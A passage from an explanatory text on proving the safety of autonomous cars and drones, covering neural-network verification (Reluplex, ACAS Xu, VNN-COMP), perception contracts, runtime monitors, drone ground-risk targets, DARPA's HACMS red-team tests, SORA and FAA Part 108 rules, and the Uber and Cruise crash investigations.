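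Much of the difficulty comes from a common building block called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Engineers call the unit active in the first case and inactive in the second.

A network with two of these units is small enough to verify by hand. Suppose x is a car's distance in metres from the centre of its lane, negative to the left and positive to the right, and y is the strength of the steering correction:

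y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1 while the car is within a metre of the centre. A quick method is to track the range of each part. Each of the two units outputs a value between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This range includes values above 1, so it does not prove the bound. The range is too wide because the method ignores that the two units cannot both be large at once.

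Splitting the problem into cases solves this, because once each unit is fixed as active or inactive, the output follows a simple straight-line formula.

| ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | Possible x | Output y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | 0 to 1 | x | 1 |
| Inactive | Active | −1 to 0 | −x | 1 |
| Active | Active | 0 only | 0 | 0 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 only | 0 | 0 |

The output stays within the limit in all four cases, so the property holds for every position in the region. If the limit had been 0.8, the first case would have produced a counterexample, such as x = 0.9.

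A network with n ReLU units, each either active or inactive, has up to 2ⁿ cases to check. Twenty units give about a million cases, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the 10⁸⁰ traffic states in the earlier example of ten road users. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

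Verifiers try to avoid most of the splits. For example, if the car is between 0.2 and 1 metre to the right of centre, the first unit is always active and the second always inactive, so neither needs to be split. In a common strategy called branch and bound, the verifier calculates ranges first, divides the problem only where they are too wide, and repeats.

### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on ACAS Xu, the drone version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. ACAS Xu advises turns instead of climbs and descents. Its table of scores took up more than 2 gigabytes, which worried developers because certified aircraft computers have limited memory. The developers explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that needed less than 3 megabytes in total.

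Each network had 300 ReLUs. Its five inputs described the distance between two aircraft and their directions and speeds, and its five outputs scored the possible pieces of advice. Earlier specialised verifiers had handled only very small networks, such as those with 10 to 20 units. Developers had tested previous versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can still go wrong on inputs between the tested ones.

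The verifier, called Reluplex, lets a unit's input and output be temporarily inconsistent and repairs the inconsistencies as it searches. It splits a unit into cases only after repairing it five times. Splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties.

| Property | Checks | Proved | Violated | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
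| "Clear of conflict" scores within a set limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice in similar conditions | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| The network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead (two properties) | 84 | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| Advice is consistent within a particular region (six properties, one network each) | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

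The 41 proofs in the first row took about four and a half days of computing. The 35 violations in the second row showed that the specification was poor, not that the networks were dangerous. They turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away.

The violation in the last row was a real fault. With a large vertical separation and previous advice of "weak left", the network should have either repeated that advice or declared the aircraft clear of conflict. Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither. Simulations had already shown the same fault, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The experiment's 130 proofs were more distinctive, because each covers a continuous region of inputs that no number of simulated encounters could cover completely.

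These proofs cover only the advice, not whether two aircraft will miss each other. Katz and colleagues suggested combining them with the earlier work on safe regions for ACAS X to find out whether following the advice prevents collisions.

The researchers also checked whether small changes to an input could change the advice, a property called local robustness. For one input, it took six seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 in any of the five numbers would alter the advice. Allowing changes ten times larger raised the time to four hours. Verification time therefore depends on the range of changes being checked as well as the size of the network.

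### Verifiers in 2026

The ACAS Xu networks are now a standard test in an annual competition for verifiers. Some of the original checks took days or never finished, but the competition allows 116 seconds for each. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that thirteen programs competed in July 2026 on up to 3,618 tasks involving 553 networks. A year earlier, only seven were ranked, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025).

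The program α,β-CROWN came first in 2026. It had also won every year from 2021 to 2025, according to Zhou, Chavez and colleagues in *Clip-and-Verify*. Their paper describes a recent addition that discards parts of the problem the verifier has already settled. They report that this can cut the running time by more than half when verifying the stability of learned controllers.

The competition's networks vary enormously in size, measured here by parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

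| Network | Parameters | What the verifier has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated quadrotor drone | 275 | The controller keeps the drone stable |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The ten properties of its advice |
| Two vision transformers (a newer design of image network) | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if each colour value changes by at most 1/255 of its range |
| Three traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | The label stays the same under pixel changes of five different sizes |
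| Classifiers of indoor objects | 0.5 to 7.4 million | The label stays the same if the camera moves or turns very slightly |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when anything from one pixel to the whole image changes slightly |

The largest network is about 10,000 times the size of an ACAS Xu network, but that ratio overstates the progress because some of the questions about it involve changing a single pixel. For the indoor classifiers, a typical camera movement is a hundredth of a millimetre, whereas a car's camera moves more than ten metres a second at city speeds. The competition's object detector takes images of only 52 by 52 pixels, and its designers replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one to make verification easier.

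The vision transformers are also cut-down versions, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The drone task simplifies the physics, using a small network trained to approximate a quadrotor's motion in two dimensions.

Many checks still end without an answer. For a new set of tasks in 2026, Kaulen trained six image classifiers with methods designed to make robustness easier to prove, then ran 10,000 checks on each with α,β-CROWN. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 were unfinished after 1,000 seconds, and these took about 35 days of computing in total.

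One of these classifiers labelled 85% of its test images correctly, but the verifier could prove robustness to colour changes of at most 2/255 for only 60% and timed out on another 14%. The same design, trained to withstand changes of 8/255, labelled only 58% correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness for 35%. Engineers may therefore have to choose between a network that is easier to verify and one that classifies more images correctly.

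The verifiers themselves can be wrong. The competition includes networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples, so a claimed proof exposes a bug in the verifier. It deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and gives 10 for a correct one. The program that came second in 2026, vibecheck, was written over two months mostly by an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It handled the competition's tasks well, but a company relying on a verifier for a car would want independent evidence that the verifier's proofs are sound.

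### When a computer rounds the numbers

Many proofs about neural networks assume exact arithmetic, but computers usually run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers to a limited number of digits. A network that is provably robust in exact arithmetic may therefore not be robust when a computer runs it.

A one-unit network is enough to show this. Suppose a car brakes whenever y is above 0.5, where

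y = ReLU(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000

In exact arithmetic, y equals x for every input between 3 and 5, so the car brakes for all of them and the decision is robust. In the common 32-bit format, however, numbers near 100 million are spaced eight apart. An input of 3 rounds down and gives y = 0, so the car does not brake. An input of 5 rounds up and gives y = 8, so it does. The program's decision is therefore not robust, even though the proof is correct for the formula.

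These weights exaggerate the effect, but much smaller rounding errors can change the outcome when an output is close to its limit. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that Reluplex did not guarantee sound results because it too used floating-point arithmetic.

The competition ran into the same problem. It used to accept counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small tolerance, so one program could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required the input to meet the conditions exactly and checked each result with one fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues say that this makes borderline results repeatable but does not settle what would happen on another system. Some verifiers, such as the French program PyRAT, can allow for rounding when they run on an ordinary processor. A car company would still have to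 show that rounding on the car's chip matches the verifier's model of it.

### Why nobody can specify a pedestrian

For ACAS Xu, engineers can define "directly ahead" as a range of distances and angles. For a camera network, the corresponding property would be "for every image that contains a pedestrian, the network reports one". A verifier would need a mathematical description of that set of images, including those of people in wheelchairs, in costumes or half hidden behind a van. Anyone who could write this description could use it as the detector instead of training a network.

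Researchers usually verify robustness instead. They take a photograph that a person has labelled and prove that small changes to its pixels cannot change the network's answer. Even a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. If each number can stay the same or change by one in either direction, the proof covers about 10¹⁴⁶⁵ images, but they all look like the original photograph to a person. The proof does not cover a photograph taken after a pedestrian steps to the left, because many pixels change by far more than it allows.

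Robustness is useful because a tiny disturbance to an image should not make a network miss a person it would otherwise detect. But a robust network can still fail to recognise people. One that reports "no pedestrian" for every image is perfectly robust. Proving that it is robust on a correctly labelled image of an empty street does not show that it will detect a person on another street.

One way to define the images a proof must cover is to generate them with another network. In one set of competition tasks, a generative network produces pictures of a vehicle ahead from five numbers, one of which is the vehicle's distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier checks that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. This gives "every image of a vehicle about 20 metres ahead" a precise meaning, but the proof covers only the images the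 generator can produce, which may not include, for example, a trailer at dusk.

Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, suggest looking for properties that hold over time. For example, objects do not cease to exist when they pass behind a lamp post or jump across the road between frames. Engineers can state such rules without defining a pedestrian. Verifying them would need new tools, because programs that work well for analyzing motion over time usually handle perhaps a dozen variables, while those that handle whole images do not account for time. The rules also would not catch a network that consistently missed the same person.

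### Limiting the permitted error

If engineers cannot prove that perception is correct, they can try to prove that the vehicle stays safe when perception is slightly wrong. Sayan Mitra and colleagues at the University of Illinois developed perception contracts for this purpose. A contract is the permitted range of perception error. The researchers first prove that the control system is safe assuming perfect perception, then work out how much error the perception system introduces and whether the vehicle can tolerate it.

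In the following-distance example from the proofs about control, the car needed a true gap of 40.4 metres. If the contract is that the car's sensors never overestimate the gap by more than 5 metres, the controller can require a measured gap of 45.4 metres, and the original proof still applies. The engineers don't have to explain how the network estimates distance, as long as the estimate stays within the contract.

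Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* reported in January 2024 that Mitra's team had proved the safety of lane tracking for cars and landing systems for autonomous aircraft. The aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the guarantees on a drone landing on an aircraft carrier. In simulations at Boeing, the method improved an aircraft's alignment before landing, and the company planned to try it on an experimental aircraft later that year.

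These tasks suit the method because the quantity to be measured is clear in advance. It is the car's distance from the centre of its lane or the aircraft's angle to the runway, so engineers can limit the size of the error. A missed pedestrian is harder to cover in a contract because the system produces no estimate to compare with the truth. Boeing's work also included checking that the runway was clear of obstacles, but the simulation result concerned alignment.

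A contract also depends on its limits holding in the conditions the vehicle meets, including fog, rain and glare. Dragos Margineantu, Boeing's chief AI technologist, said uncertainty about the team's own estimates was one of the biggest challenges. "Most errors happen when we do things that we think we know," he told Quanta Magazine.

### Statistical guarantees for perception

Mitra's team provides a statistical guarantee of whether, and to what degree, the perception network satisfies its contract, rather than a proof that it always does. The complete argument combines a proof about control with this measurement of perception, so its conclusion is no more certain than the measurement.

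The zero-failure rule for road miles shows roughly how strong that measurement is. If engineers test perception on 3,000 independent images and the error never exceeds the limit, they can claim with 95% confidence that it exceeds the limit on fewer than about one image in 1,000. A camera taking ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so the error could still exceed the limit on up to about 36 of them.

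Misreading a single image may do no harm if the network reads the next one correctly. Persistent errors are more dangerous. For example, the network might miss a person in dark clothing in every frame until the car is too close to stop. Successive images of the same scene are not independent, so counting them as thousands of separate tests would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

Another statistical method, conformal prediction, sets the error limit from the data. Engineers might measure a network's error on 999 images and rank the errors from smallest to largest. The error on a new image then has at least a 99% chance of being no larger than the 990th, if the new image comes from the same source as the others. This works for a network of any size because it uses only the measured errors.

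Researchers at Vanderbilt University include a version of this method in their verifier NNV, which came fifth in both the 2025 and 2026 competitions. Kaulen and colleagues note that the method scales better to large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. The competition tests it on stored networks, not on vehicles. The method's main assumption is that images keep coming from the same source. This is also the assumption a vehicle is most likely to break, for example when it enters a new city or meets its first snowfall.

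### Monitors with a verified fallback

Engineers can also leave the driving network unverified and check its choices with a runtime monitor that has a verified fallback, as in the online verification described earlier. Fulton and colleagues give a simpler monitor for a car approaching a stop sign. The car may always brake, but it may accelerate only if

2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv)

Here m − x is the distance to the sign, v is the car's speed, b its braking rate, A its greatest acceleration and ε the longest time between decisions. If a car travels at 10 m/s, brakes at 4 m/s², accelerates at 2 m/s² and decides every tenth of a second, the condition requires at least 14.0 metres. In that distance the car could accelerate for a tenth of a second, covering 1.0 metre, and then stop in another 13.0 metres.

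As in the following-distance example, the proof assumes the measured distance is correct, so engineers have to add a margin for sensor error. But a margin does not help if the camera misses the sign, because nothing then triggers the monitor to intervene.

Fulton and colleagues built a monitor that finds objects by comparing parts of an image with stored pictures of them. They tested it on *Road Runner*, an Atari video game in which the player must avoid a car and a coyote. They acknowledge that their method does not ensure that this matching is reliable. Matching is also much easier in a game that draws the same coyote every time than on a street where every pedestrian looks different.

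The monitor's model of motion can be wrong too. When Fulton and colleagues penalised the learning program for proposing unsafe actions, it performed worse and did not learn to avoid danger. A version that worked out the effects of its own actions produced much better safety rules than those based on the original assumptions, though the researchers describe these experiments as exploratory.

The fallback must also suit the situation. Braking is a good response to a stop sign, but the Waymo that stopped in a freeway lane near the Golden Gate Bridge shows that a stationary car can create a new danger. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so its fallback has to keep it flying.

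### What end-to-end driving changes

The methods described so far are easiest to apply when perception and control are separate. One part of the software estimates where things are, another decides what to do, and engineers can write a contract for the information that passes between them. An end-to-end driving model is a single network that turns sensor data directly into steering and braking. It may never produce an explicit estimate of the distance to the car ahead, so there may be nothing for a perception contract to limit.

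Engineers could instead try to verify the whole network from image to action. A perception error would then no longer count as a failure if the car still steered correctly. But the rule "brake for every image that contains a pedestrian in the car's path" still needs the missing definition of which images those are, and the network to be verified is larger.

The 2026 competition includes a small example of this approach, a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. A generative network produces these images from four inputs: the aircraft's position across the taxiway, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Joining the generator to the controller gives a single network with 203,000 parameters and only those four inputs. The verifier checks whether the combined network's steering stays close to that of a simpler model. A successful proof would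 not show that the aircraft stays on the taxiway, and it would apply only to images that the generator can produce.

A monitor can still supervise an end-to-end model, because it needs only the next action from the model. In the *Road Runner* experiment, the learning program chose its actions directly from the images, while the monitor separately tracked the car and the coyote. The monitor did not track the birdseed, which affects the player's score but not safety. On a road, similarly, a monitor might not need to read street names or work out which lane is fastest.

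The monitor would still have to detect everything the car must not hit. If it used the same cameras and similar training data as the driving model, both might miss the same pedestrian. A separate sensor such as radar could make shared failures less likely, but engineers would need evidence of how often the monitor and the driving model fail together, which a proof about the monitor's rules cannot provide.

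## Drones: flight records and verified software

A delivery drone carries nobody, so the people it endangers are mostly on the ground or in other aircraft. They have not agreed to the flight and may not know about it. Aviation regulators measure their exposure in flight hours instead of miles. There is also no human benchmark like the one Waymo uses, because no fleet of human pilots has delivered parcels over the same areas.

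Regulators set a target instead. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's target, explained in its *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), is fewer than one death per million flight hours among uninvolved people on the ground, so that drones put them at no more risk than crewed aircraft do. Assuming an average speed of 25 miles per hour, the American road death rate in 2013 was about 0.27 deaths per million hours, so the drone target allows nearly four times as many deaths per hour. But the road figure includes drivers and passengers, and a drone may travel farther in an hour than a car in city traffic.

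### From crashes to deaths

Engineers can estimate the risk to people on the ground by multiplying four numbers:

deaths per flight hour = crashes per hour × area struck × people per unit area × chance that a person in that area dies

Suppose a drone crashes once every 10,000 hours and strikes 10 square metres, or 10⁻⁵ square kilometres. It flies over a suburb with 5,000 people per square kilometre, and half of those in the struck area die. The result is

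10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁵ × 5,000 × 0.5 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁶

That is 2.5 deaths per million flight hours, which exceeds the target. To meet the target over the same suburb, the drone could crash no more than once every 25,000 hours. The next table repeats the calculation for other places and applies the zero-failure rule, which requires failure-free flight hours equal to about three times the required average interval between failures for 95% confidence.

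| People per km² | Most frequent crashes allowed | Crash-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | One per 25 hours | 75 |
| 50 | One per 250 hours | 750 |
| 5,000 | One per 25,000 hours | 75,000 |
| 50,000 | One per 250,000 hours | 750,000 |

A company that counted only deaths would need about 3 million flight hours without a death. A thousand drones flying two hours a day would take about four years to fly that many hours, but only 38 days to fly the 75,000 crash-free hours needed for the suburb. The shorter test depends on the other three numbers being right. For example, if each crash struck 40 square metres instead of 10, the company would need four times as many crash-free hours.

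The area struck depends partly on the angle at which the drone hits the ground. A drone that glides into the ground sweeps a longer strip than one that drops almost vertically. EASA's *Guidelines for the Assessment of the Critical Area of an Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) include a separate model for impacts steeper than 60 degrees.

A very unreliable drone can also have a long record without deaths. Suppose a drone crashes once every 100 hours over land with five people per square kilometre. In 3 million hours it would crash about 30,000 times but cause only 0.75 deaths on average, so it would have a 47% chance of causing none. It would meet the European target there, but over the suburb the same drone would kill about 250 people per million flight hours.

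Mid-air collisions have separate targets. EASA allows fewer than one per 10 million flight hours where pilots mainly keep themselves clear of other aircraft, and fewer than one per billion where air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart. Under the zero-failure rule, showing that these targets are met requires 30 million and 3 billion collision-free flight hours, respectively.

### The figures a flight record needs

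Totals of miles or deliveries are hard to compare with these targets. At an average of 60 miles per hour, 100 million miles would be about 1.7 million flight hours, little more than half the 3 million needed even with no deaths. At 40 miles per hour, it would be 2.5 million hours. A delivery count is even less useful without the average flight time, because one delivery might take three minutes and another forty.

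Judging Zipline, Wing or Amazon by the ground-risk target would require each company's flight hours by drone model and software version, and the number of people living under its routes. It would also require a count of every loss of control, including those that caused no harm, and of every time a remote pilot intervened. Without the intervention count, the data would measure the human and machine together, as Tesla's supervised miles do.

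EASA considers the risk of under-reporting deaths almost non-existent, but a drone that falls into a hedge may leave no public record unless the operator reports it. Accident investigators can find out why a particular drone fell and whether others fell for the same reason. A shared cause matters because, as with cars, one faulty update could affect much of a fleet at once. But investigators cannot calculate a failure rate unless they know how many hours the fleet flew.

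### Rebuilding two aircraft against attack

Flight hours are poor evidence about deliberate attacks, because someone who discovers a flaw can trigger it at will, perhaps on every drone of the same model. DARPA, the American military's research agency, tried to remove such flaws with formal verification in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. The programme began in 2012 and ended with a demonstration in April 2017, according to *SMACCM*, a project page from Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed some of the verified software.

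*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) is an account of the programme by its three managers. DARPA first hired professional attackers, known as the Red Team, and gave them six weeks with each vehicle, its documents and its source code. The team found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. While a small quadcopter was in the air, they made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls.

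The other aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself or carry pilots. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the Red Team broke into the helicopter within an hour by exploiting configuration and memory problems in other companies' components. The attackers came from the research firm Draper and the security firm AIS, according to Aviation Today (2016).

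Attackers often exploit memory errors. If a program reserves space for 100 characters but accepts 200, the extra characters can overwrite other data, and an attacker may be able to use them to insert instructions. Cofer's team wrote much of the new software in Ivory, a programming language designed to rule out such errors.

The team also installed seL4, a verified microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system. It separates programs and lets them communicate only through permitted channels, so an attacker who takes over the camera software cannot use it to reach the flight controls. Fisher and colleagues report that the microkernel has about 10,000 lines of code and that its original proof took 480,000 lines and 11 person-years.

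Finally, the team modelled how the parts of each aircraft's software fitted together. Each part had a contract stating what it could assume about the others and what it had to guarantee. Assuming that every part met its contract, a program could prove properties of the whole system, such as that the Little Bird would not carry out commands from a ground station that lacked the necessary authority. The engineers then used the same model to generate the code that connected the parts.

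Verification covered more of the quadcopter than of the helicopter.

| Part | Quadcopter | Unmanned Little Bird |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system of the mission computer, which handles communications | seL4, verified | seL4, verified |
| Operating system of the flight-control computer | eChronos, verified | VxWorks, a commercial system without such a proof |
| Flight-control programs | All rewritten in Ivory | Outer control loops and input/output rewritten in Ivory |
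| Camera software | Unverified, in a separate partition | Unverified, in a separate partition |

Cofer and colleagues accepted the unverified operating system in the helicopter because the mission computer separated it from the outside world. Rewriting software in Ivory also establishes less than verifying it. The language prevents memory errors but does not guarantee that a program makes the right flying decisions.

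### What the attackers could not do

The researchers proved that the software on the first version of the rebuilt quadcopter had three main properties: it was free of memory errors, it discarded every message that was malformed or lacked proper authentication, and it would eventually deliver any valid message that reached the quadcopter to the part controlling the motors. The Red Team again had six weeks and full access to the source code, but it could attack only by radio and failed to break in.

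In the second, harder test, the Red Team attacked from outside and also received full administrator rights in the partition that ran the unverified camera software, as if an earlier attack had succeeded there. During a quadcopter flight, the team destroyed the camera application but could not reach anything the aircraft needed to fly. It also could not break out of the same kind of partition on the helicopter.

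The researchers later repeated the helicopter attack in flight. DARPA's own account, *HACMS*, presents this as a sign of great confidence because two test pilots were aboard. But according to Cofer and colleagues, the Little Bird's safety pilot could disable and override its autonomous functions, so the pilots did not depend entirely on the verified software.

In the last phase, the attacks simulated a malicious insider and a compromised supplier. One used an infected maintenance device in the helicopter's USB socket to try to disable the camera. The other used malicious camera software to try to divert the aircraft into simulated forbidden airspace. The upgraded software stopped both attacks.

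In its final report, the Red Team called the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack". It found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or breaches of the separation between programs in the verified components it assessed in the last phase. This is good evidence that the redesign worked, because professional attackers had easily defeated the original aircraft but failed against the rebuilt parts even with access to the source code.

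But nobody can turn six weeks of failed attacks into a failure rate, because attackers choose their methods and learn from earlier attempts, so their attempts can't be treated like independent miles or hours. DARPA adds that nobody has hacked the system since, including at a contest at the DEF CON hacking conference, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many skilled people tried and for how long. The proofs are valuable here because they also cover attacks the Red Team never thought of, provided those attacks would have to violate one of the proved properties.

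### Secure software and safe flight

Darren Cofer, who worked on the project at the avionics company Rockwell Collins, said in Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) that the team had proved its systems contained no vulnerabilities an attacker could exploit. The paper he wrote with his colleagues claims only provable security against "many classes of cyber-attack", which is closer to what the proofs support.

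The researchers assumed that an authorised user may give any command, including one that destroys the aircraft. A drone therefore meets their specification if it obeys an authenticated order to fly into a hillside, even if the order comes from an attacker who has stolen the operator's identity. They also assumed that the hardware worked correctly. They could not prevent anyone from jamming the radio link, so they could only specify what the drone should do when it lost contact.

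Even without an attacker, a drone running memory-safe software can fly badly. If a programmer types a plus sign for a minus sign, the drone may tilt left when it should tilt right, and Ivory may not detect the mistake. The quadcopter's specification did not require it to avoid power cables, cope with gusts or land before its battery ran out.

The researchers proved that some of the Little Bird's programs did exactly what their specifications required. One was a geofence, a runtime monitor that overrides other software to keep the aircraft inside a set area. Another determined whether the helicopter was on the ground. An error in that result might stop the rotors in the air. But even a correct program can produce the wrong result if a sensor reports contact with the ground at 200 feet. An aircraft can also hit someone while staying inside its geofence.

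Fisher and colleagues describe how John Regehr, a programming-language researcher, tested compilers, which turn source code into instructions for a processor, and reported 325 bugs. A few were in CompCert, one of the two verified programs that had persuaded DARPA to fund HACMS. Those bugs were in a part nobody had yet verified and in the model of the hardware, which the proof assumed was correct. After six years of processor time, Regehr's tests had found no errors in CompCert's verified middle stages of the kind they found in every other compiler.

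HACMS had gaps of this kind too. Engineers had verified the code that the tool assembling the final software used for communication between programs in seL4, but not most of the tool itself. On the test flights, the safety pilot noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled with the new code, but a few flights are no evidence that it would meet a target of one death per million hours.

### How SORA weighs the evidence

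European regulators judge riskier drone flights with a method called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, or SORA. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, published the current version, *SORA Main Body 2.5*, in 2024, and EASA issued its own edition in September 2025. The method covers the "specific" category, which falls between low-risk flights that need no individual approval and flights that require certification much like that of crewed aircraft.

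The operator first finds the flight's ground-risk class from the drone's size, its top speed and the number of people below. A drone up to three metres across, with a top speed of up to 35 metres per second, is in class 4 over land with fewer than 50 people per square kilometre and in class 6 over a suburb with fewer than 5,000. Each tenfold increase in population density raises the class by one, so the table is a rough version of the multiplication above. Operators must use the density of the most crowded part of the route, because an average could understate the risk of a short stretch over a town.

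Precautions can lower the class. If the drone is unlikely to break through the roof of an ordinary house and most people below are indoors, the class falls by one. The method does not cover flights that remain above class 7.

The operator then rates the chance of meeting other aircraft. The ground and air ratings together give one of six assurance levels, each with a maximum acceptable rate of losing control. The level also determines who must check the design.

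| Assurance level | Evidence about the design |
|---|---|
| I to III | The national authority may accept the designer's own statement |
| IV | EASA verifies the design and issues a report |
| V and VI | EASA issues a type certificate, as it does for crewed aircraft |

Operating limits therefore strongly affect how much evidence a company needs. A company that moves its flights from a suburb to farmland can face an easier standard without changing the drone. This is reasonable because a crash there would endanger fewer people, but only if the population figures are right on the day of the flight. A festival in a normally empty field would make the official figure far too low.

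EASA does not automatically count millions of uneventful hours flown by small consumer drones towards approval in the specific category, because the new flights may take place in riskier surroundings. Robotaxi companies face the same difficulty when they use miles from easy streets to support expansion to harder ones.

SORA excludes security, although national authorities may consider cybersecurity separately, so most of what HACMS proved falls outside it. A verified geofence could still help an operator, because SORA requires evidence that the drone will not stray into neighbouring areas. SORA also does not yet cover collisions between two drones. For now, EASA expects companies with many flights to have a plan for keeping their own drones apart.

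### American rules for flights out of sight

In the United States, companies have needed case-by-case exemptions to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight. On 7 August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed general rules for such flights, known as Part 108. The law gives it until 7 December 2026 to issue the final version, which went on 10 July to the White House office that reviews regulations, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

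Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026) explains that the proposal covers operator certification, equipment for detecting and avoiding other aircraft, electronic identification and access to airspace. It mainly sets requirements for companies and their equipment rather than demanding a set number of crash-free hours. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Badgi (2026) argues that the rule could make deliveries and inspections beyond the operator's sight routine, but that American leadership in autonomous aviation depends on getting the safety arrangements right.

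The most disputed part of the proposal is who must give way. A drone would have priority over a crewed aircraft that was not broadcasting its position electronically, except in the controlled airspace around larger airports, near aircraft taking off or landing, and over the most densely populated areas. More than half of the original comments were about right of way, and the FAA invited more on the subject in January 2026, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*.

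The argument for the change is that a drone can avoid an aircraft more easily if it receives the aircraft's position. But a pilot who has to give way must first see the drone. If an aeroplane flying at 50 metres per second and a drone flying at 25 are heading straight towards each other, and the pilot spots the drone 500 metres away, they will meet in less than seven seconds. In the ACAS X example, a pilot took five seconds to follow the first warning.

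The FAA asked for comments on small portable transmitters that could make more crewed aircraft visible to drones. AVweb reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has since found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft. Flight records cannot fill those gaps before the deadline, because confirming even Europe's looser collision target would take 30 million collision-free hours. The FAA therefore has to decide which aircraft must give way long before flight records could show whether its choice was safe.

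## What crashes, recalls and investigations reveal

Investigators' reports on individual failures let readers check whether data from the miles driven beforehand would have revealed the risk of each one and whether a formal proof would have ruled it out.

Two American agencies publish most of the official findings. NHTSA investigates defects and oversees recalls. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates causes in depth and makes recommendations, but it has no enforcement powers (Education Week, 2026). A robotaxi recall usually means a software update, which the company may have installed before it files the report.

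### A pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from a crosswalk. The software was driving, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to NTSB findings quoted by Bus & Motorcoach News.

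The software kept changing its label for the pedestrian and restarted its tracking each time, so it failed to register that she was moving into the car's path, according to *Blind Spot*, a summary of the crash. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, Smart Cities Dive reports. Uber's developers had disabled the system's emergency steering and braking because those functions behaved erratically, and the car began to slow only gradually.

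At 40 miles per hour, a car travels about 100 metres in 5.6 seconds. Braking at a moderate 4 m/s² would have stopped it in 40 metres. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 21 metres from the woman, and even immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have left it travelling at about 10 miles per hour when it hit her. Emergency braking might have saved her life, but avoiding the collision would have required an earlier and better prediction.

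The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. She was watching a video on her phone, according to Fortune (2019). Fortune also reports that Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one less than five months before the crash, and that the unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. Uber later told the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact, which shows at most that the company had fixed the failure it knew about.

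More test miles might not have exposed this kind of failure, because it does not appear in the crash record when an operator takes over in time. People often cross roads away from crosswalks, so the intervention logs would have been a better place to look.

A proof that the car avoids every predicted path would not have helped either, because the prediction was wrong. The online verifier from Pek and colleagues would have accounted for her path only after dropping its assumption that she obeyed traffic rules. It might have done so in time, provided the car had recognised that she could move.

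### The Cruise crash and its disclosure

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her too. It stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains why the car moved again. After a collision, the software either kept the car in place or pulled it over, depending partly on where the impact was. It wrongly classed this impact as lateral and directed the car to pull over. The engineering firm Exponent found that the software also got the woman's location and the car's own position wrong, according to Carrier Management (2024). Cruise recalled the software on all 950 affected vehicles and wrote an update that, it said, would have kept the car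 stationary.

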